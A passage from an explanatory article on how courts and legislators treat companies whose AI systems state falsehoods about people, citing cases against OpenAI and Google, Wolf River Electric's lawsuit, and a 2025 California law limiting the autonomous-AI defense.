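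American courts have been slower to hold companies responsible. PPC Land reports that in May 2025 a court in Georgia rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI because the journalist who received the false statement had not believed it. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue his case against Google over alleged false accusations of sexual assault, according to Claims Journal (2026). That decision does not settle whether Google is liable.

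A quick correction can fall short, as it did for Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company. An overview included the false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company, and customers cancelled contracts. The company wants more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the mistake, but in November 2025 a search for complaints about the company still produced the false claim. A correction for one search may miss another worded differently, so engineers would need to test many wordings and retest after each update.

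Legislators can also rule out some legal defenses. A California law passed in 2025 stops companies from arguing in civil cases that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that they could not have foreseen it. A company that never compared its system's answers with their sources will find it harder to make that argument now that researchers can run such comparisons cheaply.
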